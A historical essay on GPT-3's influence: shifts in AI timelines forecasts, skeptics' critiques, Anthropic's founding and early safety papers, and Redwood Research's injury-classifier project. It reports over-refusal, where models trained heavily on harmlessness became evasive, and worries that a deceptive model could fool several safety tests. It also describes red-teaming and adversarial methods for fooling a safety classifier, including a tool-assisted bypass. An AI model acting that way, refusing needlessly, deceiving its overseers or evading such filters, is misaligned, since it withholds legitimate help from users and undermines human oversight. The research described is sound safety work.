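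The report gave roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. Cotra (2022) writes in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that most of the work took place between May 2019 and July 2020. Most of it therefore came before GPT-3, so the report is better evidence that Open Philanthropy already took compute seriously than that GPT-3 changed its views.

In the 2022 update, which also came before ChatGPT, Cotra moved the median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040 and the chance of it by 2036 to 35%. The first reason listed was that Cotra now thought automating AI research itself would be enough, having earlier pictured AI that could do nearly all scientific work. If the field needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that sped up its work tenfold would cut that to one year. Writing and testing code also seemed learnable from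 short tasks, which would take much less compute to train. Cotra gave more explicit weight to the possibility that a scaled-up GPT would be enough, and noted that models had beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks. The Chinchilla result pointed toward later dates, because it meant that a brain-sized model would need more data, and so did companies being slower than Cotra expected to turn language models into products.

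Even the revised date now looks late. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces most of the error to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had based that rate mainly on image classifiers, for which the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, and had then assumed a slower rate. Cotra forecast about 30% a year, but the actual rate was about 200%. With corrected inputs, a later version of the model gives a date of 2030.

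### The skeptics

Within days of the paper's release, the blogger nostalgebraist published *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020). The blogger was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2 and ran a chatbot built on it, but argued that GPT-2 had already shown what happens when a Transformer gets much bigger, and that GPT-3 only repeated this at a larger scale. The post also questioned whether the few-shot results showed much learning. On one well-known set of language tests, the first example in the prompt helped and the rest added little. For arithmetic, OpenAI had put 50 solved sums in the prompt, though someone who can already add would learn nothing from the fiftieth. Nostalgebraist considered the use of made-up words in sentences one of the most interesting experiments, but OpenAI had tried it only six times.

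One reader replied that the GPT-2 paper had made a prediction and GPT-3 had confirmed it. Much of the disagreement came from what people had expected beforehand. Those who already expected the trend to continue had little reason to change their minds, while Gwern, who had expected it to bend, had good reason to. But nostalgebraist also doubted that the trend led anywhere important. On many individual tests, the few-shot scores had levelled off by 175 billion parameters or were too noisy to extrapolate, and a few days spent preparing training data for a particular task would beat any prompt. In a 2021 follow-up, *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist wrongly predicted that bigger models would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning and that little would come of them.

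Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who had long argued that neural networks need built-in knowledge and reasoning, tested GPT-3 on everyday situations. In one example from *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), a thirsty person pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and sniffs it. GPT-3 had the person drink it and die. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model had learned how words go together but not how the world works, and that more data would make it more fluent but not trustworthy. Their examples showed that GPT-3 was unreliable, but they are weaker evidence about what it knew, because it was continuing a story, and a story that dwells on someone sniffing a drink may well be about poison.

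Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more general argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two English speakers on separate islands and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to join in their small talk. But when a bear attacks one of the speakers, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never seen a stick or a bear. Bender and Koller held that meaning links words to things outside language, so it cannot be learned from text alone. Gwern, by contrast, held that predicting text well enough requires a model to represent whatever the text is about.

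The two sides made some different predictions. Bender and Koller showed GPT-2 failing at simple addition to illustrate their point, but GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers. A defender of the octopus argument can answer that arithmetic is mostly a matter of form, and that doing it correctly doesn't prove a model understands what "stick" and "bear" mean. The argument remains tenable as a claim about what "meaning" is, but it became a poor guide to what language models would be able to do.

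Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave this view its best-known name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. A language model, they wrote, stitches together words according to probability, without reference to meaning. They worried about the energy used to train large models and about training data that was too big for anyone to check and gave most weight to the views of people who dominate the internet. They also worried that readers would take fluent output for the words of someone who meant them. They wanted developers to spend more on choosing and documenting data before building larger models. Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper, and the dispute brought the paper wide press coverage. Like people in AI safety, these researchers were alarmed by large models, but they focused on harms that were already happening and did not depend on the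 models becoming more intelligent.

### What machine learning researchers expected

The research group AI Impacts ran three surveys of researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. These surveys are a better test of whether the wider field changed its views than essays, which come from people with strong opinions. The group asked when machines, without help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

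| Survey | Responses | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| Summer 2022, two years after GPT-3 | 738 | 2059 |
| Autumn 2023, a year after ChatGPT | 2,778 | 2047 |

The date moved by two years between the first two surveys and by twelve between the last two. AI Impacts also asked when every occupation could be automated. That median rose from 2138 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, then fell to 2116 in 2023. The two questions are very similar, so the gap of decades between the answers shows how unsure researchers were of these numbers. The three surveys also reached different people, and the last one drew on six conferences and journals rather than two. Still, both medians moved sharply earlier after ChatGPT, which neither had done after GPT-3.

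Some individuals followed the same pattern. In *Updating my AI timelines*, posted after ChatGPT's release, a forecaster describes building a model that predicted human-level language models by 2030. The forecaster did not quite believe the prediction until using ChatGPT and other systems, and attributed the change of mind to earlier ignorance rather than to any major new ability in the model behind ChatGPT.

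Respondents' opinions about safety research changed sooner than their timelines. In 2016 about half wanted society to give it a higher priority, and by the summer of 2022 69% did. Because the two surveys were six years apart, they don't show how much of the rise came after GPT-3.

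## Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in early 2021 to build large language models and do safety research on them. It became by far the biggest of the organizations started between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Singh (2026) writes in *Anthropic* that the company was worth $1.5 trillion at its public share offering in November 2026.

Of the new safety organizations, Anthropic has the most direct connection to GPT-3. Five of its seven founders co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, which has 31 authors. Some of them had predicted that language models would keep improving as they got larger, so they had less reason than most to be surprised by GPT-3's performance.

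### The group inside OpenAI

Dario Amodei studied physics and neuroscience, worked on AI at Baidu and Google, and joined OpenAI in 2016. He writes on his website that he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 while vice president of research. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, both physicists, led the scaling-law measurements. Tom Brown, an engineer, is the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Jack Clark, a former journalist, ran OpenAI's policy work, and Chris Olah studied what goes on inside neural networks. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, joined OpenAI from the payments company Stripe in 2018. In an interview that McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school, she recalled that the other five had all reported to her, her brother or both at OpenAI.

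The founders' interest in safety predated their work on language models. Dario Amodei and Olah were at Google in 2016 when they helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the founders that Anthropic later released, one founder recalls talking to 20 researchers at Google to win support for publishing the paper. That founder now thinks the paper picked the wrong problems but helped persuade machine learning researchers that safety was a respectable subject.

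In the same conversation, the founders describe the scaling research as part of the OpenAI safety team's work. They thought forecasting AI progress would help get safety taken seriously. They also wanted language models good enough to train from human feedback. One founder calls this "the whole reason for scaling these models up". This recollection is convenient for a company that sells large models, but it has some support from the time. In 2019 Amodei told a reporter that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about human values.

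Amodei says GPT-2, rather than GPT-3, convinced him about scaling in 2019. Others in the group had a similar experience with GPT-2. One founder recalls using it in an airport in England to write fake news articles, and messaging Amodei that it worked and might have huge policy implications. The group then worked together on the decision to withhold GPT-2, on the scaling laws and on GPT-3.

### Leaving and incorporating

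On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei was leaving. The company praised his work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and wrote that he and a few colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Altman wished Amodei and his co-founders well and said he looked forward to working with them.

The announcement did not describe the project, so people in AI safety tried to work out what it was in a discussion thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. One commenter, who had heard that Olah and Clark were also leaving, took the departures as a sign that OpenAI was increasing AI risk more than the commenter had thought. Others noticed that Brown, McCandlish and several other members of the GPT-3 team had left. Paul Christiano left in January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center instead of joining the others. According to Contrary Research, an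 investment firm's research site, 14 people eventually followed Amodei to Anthropic.

The founders first met outdoors, masked and six feet apart, because few people could yet get a COVID-19 vaccine. Not all of them wanted to start a company. In *Building Anthropic*, one recalls doubting that more AI labs would be good for the world and arguing for a nonprofit that did only safety research. They chose a company because training large models costs more than most donors will give. OpenAI had faced the same problem in 2019, when it added a for-profit arm to its nonprofit.

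The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. The 2021 version of that purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer instead to humanity's long-term benefit (Willison, 2026). The new wording is closer to the language of effective altruism, though both versions are too broad to rule out much.

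### The first two funding rounds

Anthropic introduced itself to the public in May 2021, when it announced raising $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, James McClave, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit.

This was about three times what effective altruists had spent on the whole field of AI safety in 2019, although Anthropic would spread it over more than a year and use much of it to build models. It was also about eight times the $15 million that Andy Jones had guessed GPT-3 cost in compute and staff. Tallinn and Moskovitz had both funded work on AI risk before GPT-3 existed, so the model can't explain their interest in the subject. It may help explain why they trusted this team with so much money, since few other people had trained a model of that size.

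Anthropic's second funding round, in April 2022, raised $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round, and FTX and its sister company invested about $500 million for a stake of roughly 8%. FTX went bankrupt that November, and its bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers.

In the summer of 2022, according to Singh, Anthropic had about 50 employees and a working chatbot, Claude. Some staff feared that releasing it would make other labs rush out their own chatbots with less testing, and Amodei was concerned enough to hold it back. OpenAI released ChatGPT first, and Amodei later told *Time* that waiting had probably been right.

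### The founders' account and how it changed

The first long public account of why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI is *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a March 2022 interview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Daniela Amodei described the company as a "focused research bet" by a small group who agreed about AI research and safety. Her brother Dario described the bet as "scaling plus safety". He explained that they had been making this bet within a larger organization at OpenAI, and wanted an organization that would make every strategic decision with it in mind.

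He did not think that scale alone would turn a language model into general intelligence. He argued that such a model learns to predict what people write, and most people who write about chess online are amateurs, so even a perfect imitation of them would not play like a world champion. He expected developers to add images, outside tools and training from human feedback, and then scale up the combination. He compared scale to a rocket's fuel and engine, which are the most important parts but can't reach the moon without guidance.

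Amodei gave a shorter version in July 2023, reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He recalled that after making GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group at OpenAI believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more compute, almost without end, and that compute alone would not give a model good values. They also trusted one another, so they left together.

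*Building Anthropic* gives a more dramatic account than the 2022 interview. The founders say that none of them wanted to start a company but that they felt it was their duty. One says that with GPT-3 and the scaling laws "we could see it in front of us in 2020", and that if they hadn't acted soon, they would have reached a point of no return. The founders also show signs of unhappiness that the interview lacks. One says that OpenAI had become a worse fit over time, and another that they could no longer do their work there.

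In 2026 Daniela Amodei described the departure more gently, telling a Stanford audience that the founders had been "running towards something versus running away from something", with safety and responsibility at the center of their goals. In the same interview, she also said that it had been easier to pursue their vision outside OpenAI, and that working there had shown them their vision was "not quite this". The two motives are hard to separate, because a group with a clear idea of what it wants will notice where its employer falls short.

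The founders' belief in scaling, their belief that safety needs separate work, and their trust in one another appear in all these accounts, which is some reason to think they were real motives in 2020. The urgency appears mainly in the later accounts. In 2022, GPT-3 was mostly mentioned as one of the things the team was known for. After language models had changed the industry, it began to be described as the moment when the founders saw the future. They may have felt that urgency all along and kept quiet about it, or they may have remembered 2020 differently once they knew what followed.

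Anthropic's description of itself changed more than its account of its founding. In 2022 Dario Amodei said the company should stay reasonably close to the state of the art, not build models much bigger than everyone else's, and avoid adding to the hype. In October 2026 it filed a prospectus for its share offering. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A coalition that includes the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of racing while presenting itself as the safe choice.

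Mowshowitz also found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly. The passage from the founders' letter to investors that Anthropic displayed on its offering page is about faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases. But Amodei had also been measured about existential risk in 2022, when he called the argument that powerful AI might threaten humanity "potentially legitimate" and doubted there was much value in talking about it when researchers could work on models that already had some of the worrying properties.

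The seven founders kept control. A company they own will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects the majority of the board. All seven founders were still together almost six years after leaving OpenAI, which fits their claim that they left as a group of people who trusted each other.

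### The conflict with OpenAI's leadership

Journalists give more weight to a falling-out. Karen Hao (2026), writing for the Japanese business site Toyo Keizai Online, attributes Amodei's departure to a deep conflict with Altman over the safety of superintelligent AI. In her longer account, the book *Empire of AI* (2025), Amodei and some of his colleagues learned after Microsoft's 2019 investment that Altman had promised Microsoft more access to OpenAI's technology than they had understood. They worried that these promises would make it hard to hold back a model that turned out to be dangerous. Hao also reports that staff disagreed over GPT-3. Some of those most concerned about safety wanted more time before OpenAI gave outsiders access, while others wanted to release a product before a competitor did.

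In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published further evidence in a *New Yorker* investigation of Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that they drew on memos by several OpenAI staff, including Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist. Farrow and Marantz describe the contents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

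According to the investigation, Altman told the Amodeis that a senior executive had told him they were plotting a coup. Daniela Amodei fetched the executive, who denied saying so. A person who knew of the exchange told the reporters that Altman then denied making the accusation. Altman told the reporters that he remembered it somewhat differently, and that he had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior". Much of this comes from people on one side of a quarrel, but both sides describe a leadership in which trust had broken down.

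In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei rejected part of the journalists' explanation. He denied that the group had left because of the Microsoft deal or because they disliked commercial products, pointing out that they had built the model OpenAI went on to sell. But he said there had been many discussions about how to do such a deal, and that leaving with people you trust to pursue your own vision is more productive than arguing with someone else's.

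His denial is compatible with much of what Hao reports. People can accept a commercial deal in principle and still stop trusting the person who negotiated it. In its 2020 announcement, OpenAI mentioned no disagreement about safety and described the difference as one between research and products. That polite description proved a poor forecast, since Anthropic became one of the world's largest sellers of AI products.

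The Microsoft deal came in July 2019, ten months before the GPT-3 paper, so at least one source of the distrust had nothing to do with the new model. But GPT-3 made the argument over what Altman had promised Microsoft more consequential, because it now involved a model that the Amodeis and their colleagues had built. GPT-3 was OpenAI's first commercial language model, and in September 2020 the company gave Microsoft an exclusive license to it.

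### Why they wanted large models

The founders chose to build models instead of only studying safety because they thought some problems appear only in large models. Daniela Amodei explained in the 2022 interview that a small model asked the same question repeatedly may produce nonsense, while a large one may give the same plausible falsehood each time and defend it when challenged. She stressed that nobody thought the model intended to lie. It had learned to produce text that looked like a good answer. A plausible falsehood is more dangerous than nonsense because people may believe it.

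Dario Amodei was interested in sudden changes, such as GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition. Some people in AI safety feared that a system near human level might just as suddenly gain abilities nobody had prepared for. Amodei did not claim this would happen, but he thought researchers could at least watch abilities appear in existing models, look at what had changed inside them, and collect ideas for later.

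The founders also wanted several different safety methods that could be used on the same model. Suppose two methods each catch 90% of the bad things a model does. The second adds little if it catches the same ones as the first, but if the two fail independently, only 10% of 10%, or 1%, gets past both. Amodei called this the "P-squared problem", where *P* is the share of failures that a single method misses. Independence is hardest to guarantee in the case people fear most, a model capable of deception, because a model that can deceive one test might deceive the others for the same reason.

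He even compared large models to a company's computers, suggesting that they were infrastructure and that what mattered was what researchers did with them. The comparison understates the side effects, because a good model attracts customers, investors and imitators in a way that computers do not.

Much safety research did not require a new company to train large models. Amodei thought universities could do some of the work on understanding networks, using small models or limited access to large ones. OpenAI also continued safety research after Anthropic's founders left. In January 2022 it released InstructGPT, versions of GPT-3 that it had trained with human feedback to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model.

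The founders' argument therefore supports giving safety researchers access to large models more strongly than it supports starting another lab. In 2021, though, outsiders could send text to GPT-3 and read its output, but they could not inspect its parameters or retrain it however they liked. Anyone who wanted to do either with a model that large had to work for one of a few companies or build their own.

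### The first papers

Anthropic tested the bet in a series of papers over its first two years. Its largest early model had 52 billion parameters, less than a third as many as GPT-3, so the company was working near the frontier but not ahead of it.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Their simplest method was a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant behaved well. The model continued the text in the same style. This method applied to safety an ability that GPT-3 had demonstrated, learning from examples in the prompt. The team compared models of many sizes and found that the prompt's benefit grew with model size and that it did not make the large models less capable.

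Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) went further in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They had people talk with a model, read two possible replies at each step and choose the better one. (For harmlessness, people tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, which the team then counted against it.) From these choices the team trained a second network, the preference model, to give every reply a score *r*. The scores are meant to predict people's choices:

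probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*_B − *r*_A))

If A scores one point higher than B, people are expected to choose A about 73% of the time. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the original model to write higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for departing too far from how it wrote before.

Small models got worse at standard language tests after this training, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did not, and they improved on some tests. This is good evidence for the founders' view, because a researcher with only small models would have concluded that safety training makes models less capable. The team also found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Models trained too heavily on the harmlessness data became evasive, since refusing to answer is a reliable way to avoid doing harm.

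In a third study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) tested how well such training held up. They recruited people to try to make models say harmful things and collected 38,961 attempts on models of three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. Models trained from human feedback were harder to provoke into saying harmful things as they grew, while models without safety training showed no such trend. Greater size therefore made this kind of training work better, at least against members of the public making a limited number of attempts.

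Anthropic began its research on how models work inside with very small Transformers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed models with two layers or fewer, while GPT-3 has 96. In the two-layer models they found what they called induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared in the text and "Ada" appears again, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next.

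Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed this up in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They measured how much a model gains from context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th, since a model that uses context well should predict later tokens better. In models with at least two layers, this gain appeared abruptly early in training, at the same time as the induction heads formed. One-layer models, which cannot form these heads, showed no such jump. In small models, removing the heads eliminated much of the gain. For larger models, up to 13 billion parameters, the evidence was mostly that the heads and the gain appeared together.

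This was probably the best early explanation of the few-shot learning that had made GPT-3 famous, and it began with models that a university could easily have trained. The founders needed larger models only to check that the finding carried over. Their case for using large models was much stronger for training models to behave well than for understanding them.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), discussed what it means for policy that a model's loss falls smoothly with scale while its specific abilities are hard to predict. The smooth improvement gives companies a reason to keep investing, even though nobody can tell in advance which harmful abilities a larger model will have. Open-ended models make this worse, because people may use one for a long time before anyone asks about a subject it gets wrong. Amodei gave the example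 of cricket, which he knew nothing about and would never have thought to ask about.

Anthropic had also begun work on constitutional AI, in which developers write down a set of principles and a model judges its own answers against them. In *Building Anthropic*, the founders recall that the early versions were complicated. They simplified the method by having the model choose the answer that better fitted a principle, since language models had become good at multiple-choice questions. Anthropic published the method in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out.

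### How much GPT-3 explains

Anthropic's founders had worked on AI safety since 2016, and GPT-2 had convinced Amodei about scaling. The scaling laws also let them predict roughly how GPT-3 would perform before they trained it. GPT-3 therefore did not change their views on safety or scaling. It also does not explain why they fell out with Altman over Microsoft, or why Tallinn and Moskovitz wanted to fund safety research.

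GPT-3 turned a forecast about scaling into a working model that Anthropic's future founders had helped build and OpenAI could sell. One founder admits to having initially expected slower progress than the others did, and a successful extrapolation over two orders of magnitude of compute would have been a good reason to reconsider. The model also gave the group a record that investors could judge, and it started arguments about access, products and speed that they might otherwise have put off for another year or two.

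GPT-3 probably explains much of Anthropic's timing and initial size, but rather little of why it exists. If OpenAI had stopped at GPT-2 and the scaling laws, some of the founders would probably still have left, because their ideas and distrust predated GPT-3. But they would have found it harder to raise $124 million within months for a company that planned to train large language models, and they would have had less reason to hurry.

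## Redwood Research

Anthropic's founders thought the safety research they cared about required them to train large models. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory in Berkeley, took a cheaper approach in 2021 and tried to make alignment ideas work on models that other people had built.

### Why it started in 2021

Nate Thomas, who has a doctorate in physics, became Redwood's chief executive. Buck Shlegeris, a programmer who had been a researcher at MIRI for two years, was in charge of technology, and Bill Zito ran operations and wrote software. Thomas served on the board with Paul Christiano, who ran the new Alignment Research Center, and Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Redwood had about six people when it began its first project in August 2021, and ten by early October.

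That October, Redwood's leaders took questions from the public online. They planned to collect project ideas from theorists across the field, hire engineers to test them, and pass on whatever worked to the companies building advanced AI. They assumed a company would use an alignment technique if the pressure to use it outweighed the inconvenience. Redwood could reduce the inconvenience by solving the practical problems first.

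They thought the field was short of organizations. They guessed that about 100 people were working on alignment to reduce existential risk, and that another 30 to 100 would start if the right institutions existed. They doubted that the limits of existing AI were holding research back. They guessed that less than half of the alignment work possible with current models had been done, and that there might be ten or more untried projects as useful as OpenAI's work on using human feedback to train models to summarize text.

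They did not state GPT-3 as one of their reasons. But OpenAI had used language models built like GPT-3 for that summarization work in 2020, so they were already assuming such models in their idea of a good project.

Shlegeris gave a more personal account about four years later in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt. They recall that Redwood grew out of another project, which Shlegeris and some others abandoned in mid-2021. MIRI had more or less given up on its main line of technical research, which Shlegeris had worked on. Some graduate students elsewhere were worried about AI takeover, but their supervisors mostly were not. This account doesn't mention GPT-3 as a motive either, and like the 2021 answers, it describes a shortage of places to do the work.

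### Stories in which nobody gets hurt

Christiano proposed the first project, and Daniel Ziegler led it. Ziegler had been an engineer on OpenAI's alignment team, according to AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022).

Most alignment experiments of the time tried to improve a model's average behavior. A good average is not enough if a single failure could be catastrophic, as it might be if a very capable system deceived the people in charge of it. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) studied a harmless substitute for such a failure. Their system was given three sentences of a story and had to write a fourth without introducing an injury to any character.

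The system had two parts. The first was a generator, the 2.7-billion-parameter language model GPT-Neo, which the team fine-tuned on amateur fiction from FanFiction.net. They took the stories in alphabetical order and stopped early, so most of the training stories were about a teenage spy named Alex Rider. When a character in a prompt had to give his name, the model generated "Alex" about 70% of the time.

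The second part was a classifier, a smaller network that took the prompt and the new sentence and estimated the chance that the sentence contained an injury. The generator produced sentences until one passed the classifier. To train the classifier, the team paid contractors to label 166,210 snippets, about 10% of which contained injuries. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* describes an eight-page document of edge cases for the contractors, under which harm to vampires, elves and dragons counted as injury but harm to skeletons, zombies and AIs did not.

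The team then used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that fool a model and training it on them. They did this in three rounds:

- Contractors wrote snippets by hand that described an injury but that the classifier rated as less than 5% likely to contain one. This gave 1,492 new training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks. The team showed it several examples of paraphrasing in the prompt and kept the versions that still fooled the classifier, for another 12,514 examples.
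- Contractors rewrote snippets with a special tool, producing 4,904 more. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's estimate. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, starting with the one that lowered the estimate most.

Finally, the team had to decide how strict to make the filter, since one that rejected everything would be safe but useless. They asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered sentences, and chose the strictest setting at which people liked the filtered ones almost as much. At this setting, a sentence passed only if the classifier put the chance of injury below about 0.2%. The filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but this mattered little because the generator could try again.

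### What the team found

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary snippets | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to fool the classifier by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to fool it with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Attackers needed about twice as long to fool the final classifier as the original, with or without the tool. The successful attacks were also somewhat milder. In a small sample, the worst snippet to get past the original classifier revealed that a character had only one hand left. The worst to get past the final classifier had a character meet her smiling father in the afterlife, which implies only that he had died at some point.

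On ordinary snippets, adversarial training made no visible difference. The original classifier already missed only 2 of 2,447 injuries, so most of the reliability came from the strict setting. With so few misses, the true rate for either classifier could plausibly be anywhere between 1 in 10,000 injuries and 1 in 340, and the test could have failed to detect a large improvement. Neither classifier eliminated misses, and at the test set's rate of 2 in 100,033 snippets, a filter screening 100 million snippets would let through about 2,000 injuries.

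Redwood's first announcement of the results made them sound better than this. Several people objected, including Karnofsky, and in September 2022 the team wrote that it had fallen well short of its goal. By then Thomas had used the tool to build a much worse example in about 40 minutes. It began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" and ended in gibberish about patrol vehicles. The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass.

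The team blamed some of its own choices. It had asked contractors to write text that contained some injury but got as low an estimate as possible from the classifier, so they wrote borderline cases, and the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The team also retrained it too rarely, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. With 304 million parameters, the classifier may have been too small to learn much from the attacks anyway. When the team raised the cutoff from 0.2% to 50%, the classifier let through more than 99% of a fresh set of tool-assisted attacks, most of which did contain injuries.

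The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of the attacks, which would explain why it became harder to fool without becoming more reliable in general. The doubled attack times are therefore weak evidence that adversarial training could prevent a catastrophe.

Shlegeris now says the project went "surprisingly badly" and that Redwood should have started with something that took a month. He recalls competing with Anthropic for staff and feeling pressure to make Redwood look strong, which he regrets. Anthropic later built broadly similar filters to stop its models from giving dangerous answers. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez, a researcher there, whether Redwood's paper had helped, and learned that it had little influence.

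### What the project owed to GPT-3

The experiment would have been hard to run a few years earlier. It needed a generator that could continue almost any story sensibly, since nobody can tell whether a filter has made the writing worse if it was already nonsense. It also needed a model that could follow a plot well enough to detect an injury the text only implied. Astral Codex Ten presents the project as a test of a question that researchers had long debated as philosophy and that AI had only just become good enough to settle by experiment.

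One of the team's early examples shows how much ability the task required. Priests are aiming deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the next sentences are "A few did. And they were successful." A careful reader will conclude that Fil is in trouble. GPT-Neo and one of the smaller versions of GPT-3 continued the story as though nothing bad had happened, while the largest GPT-3 understood. If a model lets this text through because it can't follow the story, its mistake is weak evidence about alignment. The team later concluded that too many of its failures were of this kind, and that it should have picked a task in which only a capable model could do harm.

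The project also had direct links to GPT-3. Ziegler had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI. GPT-3 also generated the paraphrases through few-shot learning, and these made up about two-thirds of the adversarial training examples. GPT-Neo came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that was building open models like GPT-3.

Redwood did not need a model of GPT-3's size. GPT-Neo has less than twice as many parameters as GPT-2 and about one sixty-fifth as many as GPT-3. A determined team could probably have tried a cruder version of the experiment with GPT-2 in 2020, using people to write the paraphrases. GPT-3 made the project easier and the results more informative. It also helped create the supply of free models that a small nonprofit could modify. These effects contributed to Redwood's first project, but they do not explain why the founders wanted a laboratory.

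### The bootcamp and the turn to interpretability

Redwood also trained people for the rest of the field through its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, which it ran in January and August 2022. The first round brought 28 people to Berkeley for three weeks of intensive programming, and Redwood planned for about 40 in the second.

Shlegeris had learned web programming at a bootcamp at 19, surrounded by people desperate to change careers, and wanted to recreate that energy. He says the aim was mostly to make people who already cared about AI safety better at it. One exception was a young financial trader who said he was unlikely to give up his salary. When Shlegeris ran into him a few years later, he was working on safety at an AI company. Shlegeris estimates that perhaps most of the participants now work on AI safety, although he thinks many of them would have done so anyway.

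In late 2021, while the injury project was still running, Redwood split its research in two and devoted one half to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Anthropic had shared its unpublished work on small Transformers. Greenblatt, who had first come to help with the bootcamp, spent months studying how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He found many small rules that corrected one another and no simple way to describe them.

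Redwood's other main result was causal scrubbing, a method that tests an explanation of a network by replacing the internal activity that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that when they tested several published explanations they had thought were good, the scores were unimpressive. This made them doubt the whole approach, and Shlegeris now thinks Redwood should not have worked on interpretability at all. None of the work on very small models needed GPT-3, which is another reason not to credit GPT-3 with Redwood's whole program.

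### The money and the 2023 critique

Redwood was well funded almost from the start. Open Philanthropy gave it four grants totaling $9.42 million in 2021 and another $10.7 million in August 2022 to cover 18 months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022), which helps Jaan Tallinn choose where to give, lists $1.274 million from him to Redwood in the first half of 2022, the largest grant it published for that round. The FTX Future Fund awarded $6.6 million, but Redwood never received it. Open Philanthropy later gave another $5.3 million.

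By the end of 2022, Redwood had received about $21.4 million, more than half of what effective altruists had spent on all of AI safety in 2019. Redwood had almost no research to show when the first grants arrived, and Open Philanthropy was relying largely on its confidence in the founders and their advisers.

In March 2023, a group of outside critics argued that the bet had turned out poorly. Redwood had two papers accepted at major conferences, and the critics thought its best work was no better than that of a few doctoral students or independent researchers. They blamed a lack of senior machine learning researchers and said the injury project's failure was predictable, since hundreds of researchers had spent a decade failing to make image classifiers robust to attack. They also reported burnout and abrupt dismissals, and questioned whether Open Philanthropy could judge Redwood impartially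 when Karnofsky sat on Redwood's board and the two staffs had personal ties.

The critics put Redwood's funding at 3.5 times that of CHAI, the Berkeley center, and did not think it had produced 3.5 times as much. This comparison is too harsh, because by their own figures about a third of the money went to Constellation, a large shared office Redwood ran for other AI safety and effective altruist groups. Excluding that money, Redwood had a little over twice CHAI's budget. Even so, two conference papers and some online reports were not much for about $14 million, unless the unpublished work was unusually good. The critics who had seen some of that work thought it was generally worse than what Redwood had published.

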